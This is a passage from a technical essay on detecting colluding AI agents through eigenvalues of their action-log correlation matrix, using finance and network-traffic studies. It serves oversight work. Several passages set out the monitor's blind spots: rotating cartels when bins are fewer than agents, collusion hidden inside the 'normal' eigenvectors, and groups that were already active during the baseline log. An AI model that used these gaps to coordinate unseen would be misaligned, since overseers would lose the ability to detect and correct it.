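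The smallest of those outliers lies below the bulk, where agents who take turns would appear. When q is less than 1, a true eigenvalue below 1 − √q produces an outlier under the lower edge, at the position the same formula gives. Five bidders who mostly rotate, with pairwise correlations of −0.2, have a true eigenvalue of 0.2. In the running example, this would produce an outlier near 0.14, well below the lower critical value of 0.244. But when q is greater than 1, Baik and Silverstein proved that small true eigenvalues have no effect on the measured ones. An overseer with fewer bins than agents therefore can't find a rotating cartel this way, even if its members take turns strictly.

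### How closely the eigenvector matches the group

An outlier is evidence that a group exists. The members should have the largest weights in its eigenvector, but noise distorts the eigenvector too. The squared overlap between the measured and the true eigenvector (the square of the cosine of the angle between them) tends to

(1 − q/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + q/(ℓ − 1))

above the threshold and to zero below it. It follows from the same algebra, as 1/(1 − ℓh′), where h′ is the rate at which h changes with z. Morales-Jimenez and colleagues proved that this formula, too, holds for correlation matrices.

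For the 20 agents and 800 bins, the squared overlap is 0.82, and the other 0.18 is spread over directions unrelated to the group. In the measured eigenvector, members have weights of about 0.20, slightly below the true 0.22, and outsiders have weights of about zero. Both sets of weights have a scatter of roughly 0.03, so the overseer can identify the members almost without error.

With 100 bins, the squared overlap is only 0.22. Members have an average weight of 0.10, with a scatter of 0.06 for both members and outsiders. If the overseer accused every agent with a weight above 0.10, it would catch about ten of the 20 members and wrongly accuse about nine outsiders. An overseer may therefore have good evidence that some agents are moving together long before it can tell which ones.

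### Several groups and other kinds of noise

The spiked model assumes only a few groups. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, let the number of groups grow in proportion to N. The groups' eigenvalues then form a band of their own, which separates from the bulk only if the groups are stronger than the usual threshold requires. For r groups of equal strength, and with Q = T/N, the extra amount is approximately

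(3/2) × (1 + √Q)^(2/3) / Q^(5/6) × (r/N)^(1/3).

Because of the cube root, even a modest number of groups makes a difference. In the running example, ten groups add about 0.36 to the value of ℓ needed for a separate band, raising it from 1.5 to about 1.86. If all 200 agents belonged to ten groups of 20, each with a correlation of 0.1, the band would separate at around 200 bins instead of 56. Without that separation, the overseer can't easily count the groups, because there is no gap between them and the noise. Rejecting independence is no harder, since so many groups push the top of the spectrum past the Marchenko-Pastur edge anyway.

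The threshold formula also assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026) studies a related model, a symmetric noise matrix whose entries have different variances. These differences often raised the threshold but sometimes lowered it. Standardising removes differences in variance between agents, but not between busy and quiet hours, so an overseer should expect the threshold to shift somewhat but cannot predict the direction from this result alone.

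Unusual noise can also change the eigenvector's behaviour. In the Marchenko-Pastur case, the overlap grows smoothly from zero as a group crosses the threshold. According to *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026), which treats a spike added to a general noise matrix, the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value when the outlier appears if the density of eigenvalues falls to zero faster than linearly at the edge of the spectrum.

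An overseer who doubts the assumptions can measure the threshold directly. The overseer shuffles each agent's series as before, adds a weak common series to 20 agents chosen at random, and records whether the largest eigenvalue exceeds the critical value. Repeating this at different strengths shows how strong the common series must be for the test to detect the group, given these agents' own distributions of activity.

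### Below the threshold

A group below the threshold still slightly shifts the eigenvalues other than the largest. A likelihood-ratio test can use those shifts, because it compares how probable the whole set of eigenvalues is with and without a group. Several authors have described the threshold as a fundamental limit on detection from eigenvalues, which Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, call too pessimistic. They agree that a test of the largest eigenvalue alone is useless below the threshold. For large matrices, such a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects a real group 5% of the time.

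The test turns out to be fairly simple. Take the point ℓ(1 + q/(ℓ − 1)), where the outlier would have been, and add up the logarithms of the distances from every eigenvalue to that point. If the sum is smaller than independent agents would produce, the eigenvalues lie slightly too close to the point, which is evidence of a group. (The full statistic includes a small correction when the variance of the noise is unknown.)

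Onatski and colleagues' formulas give the highest power that any eigenvalue test can have at the 5% level. For the 20 agents in the 50-bin log, with ℓ = 2.9, just below the threshold of 3, this is 29% if the overseer knows the noise variance and 21% otherwise. The lower figure is probably the better guide here, because standardising fixes the sum of the eigenvalues and so discards the information in it. A simpler test that uses only the variance of the eigenvalues has a power of 12% for the same group. For a group about half as strong, even the best test has a power of only 7% to 10%. The eigenvalues therefore carry some information below the threshold, but an overseer who can wait for another 150 bins should do so.

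An overseer who is willing to assume something about the group can do more. Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample*, consider the case at hand, in which k of N series are positively correlated and the rest are independent. Their simplest method, the squared-sum test, adds up all the agents' standardised actions in each bin, squares each total and sums the squares over the log. It needs no eigenvalues, and because the weights are equal and fixed in advance, it avoids the inflation that comes from choosing them after seeing the data. For the 20 agents and 50 bins, its power works out at about 24%, similar to the best eigenvalue tests. However, anything that slightly affects every agent, such as a shared news feed, will set it off much more easily than a group of 20 will.

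For very small groups, comparing pairs of agents works better than looking for outlier eigenvalues. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the largest correlation in the matrix reliably reveals a group if ρ is at least √(5 ln N / T), which is 0.18 in the running example. To produce an outlier eigenvalue, ρ must exceed 0.5 for a pair, 0.25 for three agents and 0.17 for four. An overseer who looked only at eigenvalues would therefore miss pairs that are obvious in the correlation matrix. The eigenvalue test becomes the more sensitive one at about four agents, and its advantage grows with the size of the group. Both tests take little compute, so the overseer can run both, with a stricter significance level for each.

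Between these extremes, the overseer can search over groups. The scan test of Arias-Castro and colleagues applies the squared-sum test to every possible set of k agents and keeps the largest result. For five agents with a correlation of 0.1, a bound from their proof implies that fewer than 800 bins give at least an even chance of detection, whereas the largest eigenvalue needs about 1,900. A computer can check all 2.5 billion sets of five among 200 agents, but not the roughly 10²⁷ sets of 20. The same bound also suggests that searching for a group of 20 would gain nothing, since it guarantees an even chance of detection only at about 160 bins, compared with 100 for the eigenvalue test.

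Statisticians call the general problem sparse principal component analysis. The aim is to find a direction of high variance that involves only a few of the series. In *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*, Berthet and Rigollet (2012) proved that the best possible test uses a "sparse eigenvalue", the largest variance of any combination of at most k series. Computing this also requires searching through all the sets, so they developed a relaxed version that a computer can solve efficiently. The relaxed test can detect groups with signals nearly as weak as the best possible test can, and it did well on simulated data.

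Some gap between what is detectable and what is computable seems to remain. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys the evidence, for N and T of similar size. Exhaustive search can identify the members of a group when ℓ − 1 is as small as about √(k/N). The known fast methods need ℓ − 1 to be about k/√N if the group is smaller than √N, and they need it to stay at a fixed level, as the ordinary eigenvalue test does, if the group is larger. For 200 agents √N is 14, so a group of 20 falls where no known fast method does much better than the ordinary eigenvector. (These are statements about how quantities grow with N, so for 200 agents they are only a rough guide.)

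Researchers have proved that a broad class of algorithms, those that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, fail in this range for many such problems. Nobody has proved that a better fast method is impossible, and Wein urges readers not to be overconfident about what follows from the low-degree results. *Computational and statistical lower bounds for low-rank estimation under general inhomogeneous noise* (2025) finds that the gap persists in some models when the noise level varies from entry to entry.

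### Counting the groups

If several eigenvalues lie above the bulk, the overseer can reliably count at most as many separate patterns as there are true eigenvalues above 1 + √q. Onatski and colleagues, following earlier work, call this number the "effective number of identifiable signals". The count will leave out weaker groups whatever method the overseer uses.

Parallel analysis compares the largest measured eigenvalue with the largest from simulated or shuffled data, the second with the second, and so on. It counts eigenvalues until one fails to exceed, say, 95% of its counterparts. In the running example, suppose that two rings of 20 agents each have internal correlations of 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Their outliers lie near 7.0 and 3.3, the next eigenvalue is about 2.2, and parallel analysis correctly counts two.

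Parallel analysis can fail when one pattern dominates. Suppose a news feed gives every pair of agents a correlation of 0.4. The feed then accounts for 40% of each agent's variance, and the other eigenvalues shrink to 60% of their former size because the total must still be 200. The edge of the bulk falls from 2.25 to 1.35. If 20 agents also have a correlation of 0.1 in what remains of their activity, their outlier falls from 3.28 to 1.97. That is far outside the new bulk but below the 2.2 or so that shuffled data would give, so parallel analysis counts only the feed. An analyst can correct for this by using regression to remove the first pattern from every agent's series, standardising what is left and repeating the test.

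Eigenvalue-ratio methods need no simulated data. They divide each eigenvalue by the next one down and place the cut where the ratio is largest. Neighbouring eigenvalues near the edge of the bulk differ by only about 2% here, so a real gap stands out, and shrinking the whole bulk leaves the ratios within it unchanged. But the largest ratio tends to come after the strongest pattern. For the two rings, the ratios are about 2.1 (7.0 to 3.3) and 1.5 (3.3 to 2.2), so the method counts one ring when there are two. With the news feed, the first ratio is about 40, far larger than the ring's 1.5. An overseer can instead look for the last ratio that is clearly larger than those inside the bulk, which finds the second ring in both cases but again requires a critical value from simulation.

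## Eigenvector tests in finance and traffic

Noise distorts the weights in an outlier's eigenvector, so an overseer needs tests to decide which weights are meaningful. Researchers who study stock markets and traffic networks mostly use four. They compare the distribution of the weights with what noise would produce, estimate how many members carry most of the weight, check the signs of the weights, and see whether the same eigenvector appears in later data.

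### Testing an eigenvector

If 200 agents act independently, no combination of them is special, so each eigenvector points in a random direction. Its weights then look like draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√200, about 0.07. Physicists call this the Porter-Thomas distribution. They usually multiply the weights by √N, where N is the number of agents, to compare them with the standard normal curve.

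A single large weight is weak evidence of coordination. The largest of 200 noise weights is typically about 0.2 in size, which is also the typical weight of a member of the ring of 20 agents with a correlation of 0.1. But the ring produces about ten weights that large, while noise produces about one. Kurtosis measures this kind of excess. For weights that average about zero, it is the mean fourth power of the rescaled weights, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution.

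The inverse participation ratio uses the same fourth powers without the rescaling:

I = u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + … + u_N⁴

where the u's are the weights, whose squares add up to 1. The inverse, 1/I, is the participation number, an estimate of how many agents contribute to the eigenvector. Suppose four agents have weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The fourth powers are 0.410, 0.026, 0.026 and 0.002, which add up to 0.46, so the participation number is 2.2. All four agents take part, but one of them dominates. In the toy log, agents A, B and C each have a weight of 1/√3 and D has zero, which gives exactly 3.

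The participation number is N if all weights are equal and 1 if a single agent has all the weight. For a noise eigenvector it is about N/3, because most weights are small and a few are large. With 200 agents that is 67, give or take 8. The table gives approximate values for groups from the running example.

| Eigenvector | True eigenvalue | Participation number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 67 |
| Ring of 20, correlation 0.3, 800 bins | 6.7 | 21 |
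| News feed, correlation 0.03 between all pairs, 800 bins | 7.0 | 170 |
| Ring of 20, correlation 0.1, 800 bins | 2.9 | 26 |
| Ring of 20, correlation 0.1, 100 bins | 2.9 | 60 |

The strong ring and the news feed have almost the same eigenvalue, but their participation numbers differ by a factor of eight. The overseer can easily recognise the weak ring in 800 bins. In 100 bins, noise spreads so much weight over the outsiders that the participation number more than doubles, and the overseer can no longer use it to tell the eigenvector from a random one.

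The signs carry information that the fourth powers discard. If nearly all the agents have the same sign, the eigenvector is a common mode, a pattern that noise would practically never produce among 200 agents. If the agents fall into two camps with opposite signs, one camp tends to be active when the other is quiet. (Only relative signs matter, since flipping all of them gives an equally valid eigenvector.)

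The signs of the weights have a different meaning for a small eigenvalue. Two agents with a correlation of c have eigenvalues of 1 + c, with equal weights, and 1 − c, with opposite weights. If the agents act almost identically, c is close to 1 and the second eigenvalue is small, because the difference between their actions hardly varies. Heavy weights with opposite signs at the bottom of the spectrum therefore point to near-copies. When bidders take turns, the sum of their actions hardly varies, so their weights have the same sign. An overseer who finds an outlier below the bulk can use the signs to tell a pair of near-copies from a bid rotation.

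To test stability, the overseer computes the eigenvectors for two separate periods and compares them by their scalar product, which is the sum of the products of each agent's two weights. Identical eigenvectors give 1 (or −1), and unrelated ones give a value within about 0.07 of zero for 200 agents. The overlap matrix is the table of scalar products between all the outlier eigenvectors of one period and those of another.

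Noise lowers the overlap between two measured eigenvectors even if the group never changes. In a 400-bin log, the measured eigenvector of the weak ring has a squared overlap of 0.68 with the true one, or a cosine of √0.68. If the overseer cuts the 800-bin log in half, the errors in the two halves' eigenvectors are unrelated, so the scalar product of those eigenvectors will be only about √0.68 × √0.68 = 0.68. A value of 0.68 is therefore not evidence that the membership has changed.

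### Stock returns

Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues, in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, studied 406 stocks from the S&P 500 over 1,309 trading days from 1991 to 1996. If the stocks were unrelated, their correlation matrix would have eigenvalues up to 2.42. The largest observed eigenvalue was 25 times that, or about 61. Its eigenvector had roughly equal weights on all the stocks and so represented the market as a whole, which is why finance papers call it the market mode.

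Such a strong common mode lowers the edge of the bulk, as in the earlier example of a dominant news feed. The market took 15% of the total variance, so Laloux and colleagues multiplied both edges of the bulk by

σ² = 1 − λ₁/N

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. This lowers the upper edge from 2.42 to 2.06. Several eigenvalues still lay above it, and these also leave less variance for the noise, so they next chose the σ² that best fitted the bulk. The result was 0.74, which puts the edge at 1.79. The bulk then accounted well for 94% of the eigenvalues, with the other 6% (about 24) clearly above it.

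For the weaker news feed in the table above, with an eigenvalue of about 7, σ² is 0.96 and the edge falls only from 2.25 to 2.17. The correction is partly circular, because the eigenvalues being tested help to set the edge through the fitted σ². The correction also assumes that the common mode accounts for the same share of variance in every series, but some agents may ignore the feed.

Laloux and colleagues also compared the weights of five eigenvectors from well inside the bulk with the normal curve, and found an extremely good match with no adjustable parameters. The market mode's weights clearly did not match it. The results were very similar when they used correlations between the stocks' volatilities instead of their returns. This is encouraging for action logs, because volatility measures how active a stock is, whichever way its price moves.

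The inverse participation ratio comes from the physics of disordered metals, where it measures whether an electron's wave spreads through the material or stays in one place. *Universal and non-universal properties of cross-correlations in financial time series* (Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 1999) applied it to the 1,000 largest US stocks, using 6,448 half-hourly returns per stock from 1994 and 1995. If the returns had been uncorrelated, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix should have ended at 1.94, but the largest was about 50. For the eigenvectors of several other large eigenvalues, the ratio was four to five times the 0.003 expected from noise. The reciprocal of the ratio approximates the number of companies in a group, which implies groups of about 70 to 80, though the paper reports approximately 50.

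They found even higher ratios at the lower end of the spectrum, up to 0.35, which corresponds to about three companies. They took the small eigenvalues to mean that these companies were uncorrelated with one another, but reached the opposite conclusion in a longer study of the same data, *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 2001). The two largest weights in the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue belonged to the chip makers Texas Instruments and Micron, which had the highest correlation in the sample, at 0.64. The next two eigenvectors featured the second and third most correlated pairs. In all three, the weights of the two companies had opposite signs, as the two-agent example predicts. An overseer could easily make the same mistake and take a small eigenvalue as a sign of independence.

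The 2001 study applied all four tests. About 20 eigenvalues at the two ends of the spectrum had eigenvectors whose kurtosis differed significantly from 3, while the rest were consistent with noise. Almost all the weights in the market mode had the same sign. Its participation number was about 600 out of 1,000 for the half-hourly returns, and about 320 out of 422 for a separate set of daily returns. The researchers also used the market mode's weights to combine the stocks into a single series, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the S&P 500.

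A participation number alone can fail to distinguish a real pattern from noise. After Plerou and colleagues removed the market's influence by regression, the second eigenvector had a participation number of about 300, close to the 333 expected from noise. But its eigenvalue was an outlier, and its weights grew roughly with the logarithm of each company's market value, so it reflected large companies moving together rather than a random direction.

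The stability test compared eigenvectors from different windows of 1,612 half-hourly returns. The market modes of two windows a year apart had an overlap of about 0.85, and the three or four largest eigenvectors remained recognisable for up to a year. In the daily data, the market mode still had an overlap of about 0.8 after 30 years. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues nearer the edge were less stable, but noise distorts those eigenvectors most, so some of this instability is to be expected.

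Stability is good evidence that a pattern is real, but it does not show that the members are coordinating. Plerou and colleagues attributed the most stable eigenvector, the market mode, to news that reaches every company, such as interest rate rises. An overseer who treated a long-lasting eigenvector as a sign of collusion would first flag the pattern produced by the daily timetable.

The strongest evidence that the outliers contain real information came from a forecast. Plerou and colleagues used correlations from 1994 to choose portfolios with the lowest risk for a given return, then compared their predicted variance with their actual variance in 1995. With the full correlation matrix, the actual variance was about 170% higher than predicted. When they kept only the 13 largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, the excess fell to about 25%, which suggests that the bulk was of little use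 for predicting 1995. An overseer could run a similar check by testing whether a group found in one week's log is also correlated in the next.

More recent data also contain a strong market mode, but its eigenvector does not fully describe the state of the market. In his undergraduate thesis, *Analysis of the Principal Components of Correlation Matrices*, Gómez Morales (2026) reanalysed daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 2012 to 2023. He computed a correlation matrix for each short moving window and squared the weights of its first eigenvector to get each company's share of a total of 1. He then used a clustering algorithm to group windows with similar shares. With 40-day windows and five groups, the COVID-19 period stood out as a distinct state of the market. However, neither the leading eigenvalues nor the eigenvectors accurately reproduced the states he found by clustering the full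 correlation matrices. Squaring also removes the signs of the weights, so an overseer using this method could not tell a common mode from two opposing camps.

### Internet and road traffic

Network traffic is closer to an action log than stock prices are, since it consists of counts per time bin. In *Large Scale Cross-Correlations in Internet Traffic*, Barthélemy, Gondran and Guichard analysed Renater, the French research network. They counted the traffic in each direction between every pair of 26 routers, a total of 650 connections. The counts covered five-minute bins from 8 am to 6 pm for two weeks, or 1,680 bins. To keep busy routers from dominating the analysis, they used the logarithm of the ratio between successive counts, which measures relative change.

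The largest eigenvalue was about 200, nearly a third of the total, and all the weights in its eigenvector were positive. The rest of the spectrum did not fit the standard bulk. With Q = T/N = 2.58 (q = 0.39), the edge should have been 2.63, but the researchers got a reasonable fit only by setting Q to 1.1, which moves the edge to 3.82. They attributed this to traffic that persists from one bin to the next for about 11 minutes, so that the 1,680 bins held only as much information as some 700 independent ones. Using the nominal edge would have misclassified some of the noise as outliers.

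The size of this adjustment is uncertain because the fit did not correct for a common mode. If one eigenvalue accounts for 200 of the 650 units of variance, the others average at most 0.69, whereas the fitted curve has an average of 1. The lower Q may therefore reflect more than persistence. About 20 eigenvalues were still above the higher edge. Barthélemy and colleagues measured participation as 3/I, which gives N for a noise eigenvector instead of N/3. Apart from the largest, the outliers scored far below 650, with between a few and a few hundred connections taking part.

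The heaviest weights in the first eigenvector had two main causes. The first, a trivial one, was that traffic from router i to router j always correlates strongly with traffic from j to i, because a request for a web page brings a reply. An overseer who logged each agent's sent and received messages as separate series would have the same problem. Barthélemy and colleagues found the second cause by counting how often each router occurred among the 30, 50 and 100 heaviest connections. A few routers occurred far more often than in simulated data, and similar peaks appeared in the other outlier eigenvectors. The researchers called these routers "active centers". Each exchanged data with many others, so changes in its traffic affected many connections at once.

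*Analysis of Inter-Domain Traffic Correlations* (Rojkova and Kantardzic, 2007) used a week of five-minute traffic counts from seven routers on a university network in Louisville, Kentucky. The data had 497 series and 2,015 bins, which gives almost the same q as the running example. The predicted bulk ran from 0.25 to 2.24, and the largest eigenvalue was only 8.99. Its eigenvector had a participation number of 22, and the kurtosis of the weights was 23.2. (These measure nearly the same thing, since the kurtosis is about N times I when the weights average zero, and 497/22 is 22.6.) Just over half of the weights had the same sign. The first eigenvector therefore represented a small group, and the network had no common mode comparable to the stock market's.

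| Study | N | T | Upper edge | Largest eigenvalue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laloux and colleagues, daily returns | 406 | 1,309 | 2.42 | 61 | 15% |
| Plerou and colleagues, half-hourly returns | 1,000 | 6,448 | 1.94 | 50 | 5% |
| Barthélemy and colleagues, Renater | 650 | 1,680 | 2.63 | 200 | 31% |
| Rojkova and Kantardzic, Louisville | 497 | 2,015 | 2.24 | 9 | 2% |

Rojkova and Kantardzic counted 57 eigenvalues above the edge of 2.24, but some were probably noise. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to 3.5 had inverse participation ratios close to zero, like those in the bulk. Traffic at Louisville was presumably correlated from one five-minute bin to the next, as it was on Renater, which would have moved the true edge well above 2.24.

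They also ran experiments closely relevant to overseeing agents. In the first, they picked normally unrelated traffic series and made them correlate for three hours. With two or ten series, their monitoring measures hardly changed. With 20, the largest eigenvalue rose from 10 to 12, and the leading eigenvectors no longer matched the earlier ones.

Much of this result follows from the fact that a group's true eigenvalue can't exceed its number of members, even if they are perfectly correlated all the time. Ten series can therefore reach at most 10, which is no higher than the largest eigenvalue that was already there. Watching only the top of the spectrum would miss such a group, although the group might well produce an outlier further down. Rojkova and Kantardzic traced the ten series by following changes in the weights of all the outlier eigenvectors, but they report that this raised many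 false alarms.

When the group of 20 came to dominate the first eigenvector, the network's usual pattern moved to the second. An overseer who matches eigenvectors by rank would think both patterns had changed, so it is better to match each one with the earlier eigenvector it overlaps most.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave subsets of the 20 series different shared signals, such as a sine wave and a quadratic curve. The heaviest weights in the first eigenvector tended to group by type of signal. The first experiment had made unrelated series correlate, and a third did the reverse, replacing three hours of traffic in the most correlated series with random values. The largest eigenvalue again rose from 10 to 12, although one would expect it to fall. The rise may have occurred because the replacement started and stopped at the same moment in every series, which produced simultaneous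 jumps.

Road traffic fits the theory less well. *Collective Behavior in the North Rhine-Westphalia Motorway Network* (Wang, Gartzke and colleagues, 2022) analysed speeds on 1,179 sections of German motorway over the 1,440 minutes of a day, along with two smaller regions of 679 and 372 sections. It treated workdays and holidays separately, which gave six correlation matrices. In all six, even the small eigenvalues departed clearly from the Marchenko-Pastur law. This is expected, because speeds change little from one minute to the next and the whole network follows the time of day.

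Wang and colleagues had no usable bulk, so they used the fifth eigenvector as their benchmark for noise. Its weights passed the Anderson-Darling test for normality in four of the six cases. In the first eigenvector, between 42% and 59% of the sections took part, as measured by the participation number. Noise would give about 33%, so this figure alone is not very striking. The signs of the weights gave clearer evidence, because the heaviest weights in the first eigenvector mostly had the same sign, while those in the fifth were split about equally between positive and negative. They concluded that a common force was acting on these sections.

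### Treating the common mode as normal

The studies above look for groups of series that are correlated over the whole log. Network engineers more often want to detect unusual activity in a particular time bin, so they use eigenvectors in the opposite way. They treat the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as normal background and search for anomalies in what remains.

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, introduced this "subspace method" for internet traffic. They used a week of traffic in ten-minute bins (1,008 of them) from networks with 41 or 49 links. The method has three steps:

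1. Compute the eigenvectors of the link traffic and combine the links into one series for each. Label eigenvectors as normal, starting from the largest, until a series contains a spike of more than three standard deviations. Here, this left four normal eigenvectors, which mostly captured the daily cycle.
2. For each time bin, subtract the part of the traffic that the normal eigenvectors account for, then square what is left on each link and add up the results.
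3. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold that normal traffic would cross in, say, 0.1% of bins.

In one data set, the method found all nine large anomalies, with one false alarm in 999 normal bins. In the hardest of the three data sets, it found five out of six, with ten false alarms in 1,002. These figures are approximate because Lakhina and colleagues had to define the true anomalies with other statistical methods, which were sometimes wrong.

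The method is appealing for AI agents because it would treat activity driven by a shared timetable or news feed as background. But as Lakhina and colleagues point out, it can't detect an anomaly that lies entirely within the normal eigenvectors. It would miss colluding agents that traded only when a news feed prompted everyone else to trade, and in the same proportions.

Three years later, *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, 2007) found that the results depend heavily on how many eigenvectors the analyst labels as normal. (PCA, or principal component analysis, is the statistical name for this use of eigenvectors.) The researchers tested the method on two research networks, Abilene in the United States and Geant in Europe, and inspected the alarms by hand. For one version of the Geant data, the false-positive rate ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as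 the number of normal eigenvectors varied between two and six. For another, it rose from 9.2% to 31.6% when the number increased from six to eight.

None of the usual rules for choosing how many eigenvectors to keep worked reliably. The three-standard-deviation rule kept too few in one case, which tripled the false-positive rate, and none in another. Comparison with a random matrix, similar to the parallel analysis described earlier, kept far too many, because it identifies every pattern that is more than noise, including large anomalies. Deciding which of those patterns are normal requires a separate judgment.

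A large enough anomaly can even become part of the method's model of normal traffic. Ringberg and colleagues describe a brief but drastic event on Geant that went largely undetected because it dominated one of the leading eigenvectors. They suggest filtering out large anomalies before computing the eigenvectors. A big enough group of colluding agents could escape detection in the same way if it was already active when the overseer recorded the "normal" log. *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, a follow-up on the causes of this sensitivity, uses a version of the method that correlates different measurements from a single router instead of comparing many locations.

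### How the groups got their names

In all of these studies, the researchers needed outside information to work out what a group was. Plerou and colleagues listed the ten stocks with the most weight in each outlier eigenvector and looked up their industry codes. In one eigenvector, these stocks were banks. In others, they were carmakers, drug companies, paper manufacturers, or oil and gas firms. But one eigenvector had a mixture of telecoms, metal mining and banking stocks, which the industry codes could not explain. The researchers examined these companies and found that they all did a lot of business in Latin America.

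At Louisville, the seven series with the largest weights in the first eigenvector came from the same type of network switch, one at each of the seven routers. Rojkova and Kantardzic could identify this pattern only because they knew what equipment each series came from. On Renater, each connection was labelled with its two routers, and Barthélemy and colleagues used these labels to find the active centres. They could not tell from the traffic whether those routers were very active or just very popular with others. Lakhina and colleagues traced anomalies to their source using the network's routing table, which lists the links that each flow of traffic uses. This is much harder without such a table, and Ringberg and colleagues regard finding the responsible flow as an inherent difficulty of the method.

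Wang and colleagues found the cause of the one-sided pattern of weights hard to identify, even with a map of the motorways. They split the day into periods and compared each with data on congestion and lorries. The pattern appeared in the afternoon rush hour and at night, but not in the morning rush hour or at midday. Congestion could not be the whole explanation, since in the busiest regions it was high in both rush hours and low at night. For the full network, 79% to 85% of the sections that stood out either over the whole day or at night stood out in both. The researchers therefore attributed the all-day pattern mainly to freely flowing traffic, which is plausible, but the overlap is not a direct test of it.

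An overseer of AI agents would need similar labels, such as each agent's underlying model, operator, prompt and data feeds. The overseer can test a label by counting how many of the agents with the largest weights share it. If 40 of the 200 agents use a certain model, about four of the 20 agents with the largest weights should use it by chance, and ten or more would do so in only about one log in 700. An overseer who tries many labels should demand stronger evidence, because one of them may fit by chance. The Latin American explanation carries the same risk because it was proposed after looking at the companies.

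Even a label that fits well does not show why the stocks move together. Bank shares may move together because all banks respond to interest rates, or because traders sell other banks' shares when one bank's shares fall. Plerou and colleagues sketched a model in which stocks influence one another directly. They noted that, within groups of stocks that push each other in the same direction, this model can lead to the same equations as a model with a common outside influence.

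## Shared inputs, mutual influence and collusion in the correlation matrix

The correlations of AI agents are as ambiguous as those of bank shares. The argument has two premises:

1. The spectral test is a function of the correlation matrix. The overseer calculates the eigenvalues, participation numbers and signs from that matrix and from nothing else.
2. Different causes can give the same correlation matrix.

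The test alone therefore cannot identify the cause. If two explanations give every possible matrix the same probability, seeing the matrix should not change the odds between them.

The first premise is true by definition. (Shuffled logs help set the critical value, but they preserve only each agent's own distribution of activity.) The second can be proved with two simple models of the 200 agents.

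### Two models with one matrix

In the first model, the agents follow a common input, such as a news feed, and never observe one another. Each agent's standardised action is √0.05 times the input plus √0.95 times its own noise. Every pair has a correlation of 0.05, so the top eigenvalue is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, and the other 199 are all 0.95.

The second model has no input. Each agent responds to the group's average action, m, with strength c:

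xᵢ = c·m + √0.95·eᵢ

where the e's are independent noise with variance 1. The agents keep reacting to one another until their actions settle, which takes much less than one fifteen-minute bin. Averaging both sides over the agents gives m = c·m + √0.95·ē, where ē is the average noise, and so

m = √0.95·ē / (1 − c).

If slightly more agents than usual happen to be active, the average rises, the agents respond, and the average rises again. These rounds of reaction multiply the original imbalance by 1/(1 − c).

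The difference between two agents does not grow in this way, because both add the same c·m. Any combination whose weights add up to zero therefore keeps a variance of 0.95, as in the first model. The equal-weight combination has a variance of 0.95/(1 − c)², which matches the first model if it equals 10.95. That requires

1/(1 − c)² = 1 + Nρ/(1 − ρ) = 11.53

or c of about 0.71. The two covariance matrices then have the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors, so they are identical in every entry. Each agent has a variance of 1 in both models, so the correlation matrices are identical too. If the noise and the input are normally distributed and the bins are independent, no other statistic can separate the models either, because means and covariances determine everything about a normal distribution.

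Every group in the running example has such a counterpart. In the table, c is how strongly a group's members must respond to the group's average to produce the same correlation matrix as a shared input.

| Group | Correlation | True eigenvalue | c, reacting within the bin | c, reacting one bin later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 agents | 0.05 | 10.95 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| All 200 agents | 0.03 | 7.0 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
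| Ring of 20 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Ring of 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The last column is for agents that respond to the average of the previous bin, which replaces (1 − c)² with 1 − c² in the formula. This delay considerably weakens the signal of mutual influence. With c = 0.71, the top eigenvalue falls from 10.95 to about 2.0, although wider bins would restore most of the loss.

The equivalence also holds for logs that record only whether an agent acted. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, compare a model in which a hidden common cause drives a set of yes-or-no variables with one in which each variable responds to the average of them all. They prove that, for a suitable distribution of the hidden cause, the two models give the same probability to every pattern of yeses and noes. The proof uses the identity

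e^(a²) = (1/√π) ∫ e^(2at − t²) dt

with the integral running over all values of t. Let a be proportional to the number of agents that act minus the number that do not. The left side is then the term by which mutual influence makes one-sided patterns more likely. On the right, a is no longer squared, so for any fixed t the expression splits into a separate factor for each agent. The agents therefore behave as if they were independent of one another and shared a hidden input t.

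Kruis and Maris add a third equivalent model, in which the variables are independent but the researcher sees only the cases where some joint effect occurred. Suppose a trading platform keeps detailed logs only for hours with sharp price movements, which happen when most agents buy or most sell. In those hours the agents will appear to trade together, even if they share no input and never influence one another. An overseer who receives only incident logs should expect such correlations.

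Psychologists studying intelligence faced the same ambiguity. According to *Exploratory graph analysis*, van der Maas and colleagues showed that data that fit a single general factor can also come from a network in which every variable affects every other.

In finance, the market mode may come from investors' own trading rather than from shared news, which Plerou and colleagues supposed was the source. Raffaelli and Marsili's model, in *Dynamic instability in a phenomenological model of correlated assets*, starts with stocks whose returns are uncorrelated. Investors choose portfolios using past correlations, and their trading moves the prices. The resulting matrix has one large eigenvalue and N − 1 equal ones, just as a shared input would give. Because the large eigenvalue's size fits either explanation, their evidence that real markets work this way is its sudden changes over time, which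 resemble those in the model. They accept that outside events matter too.

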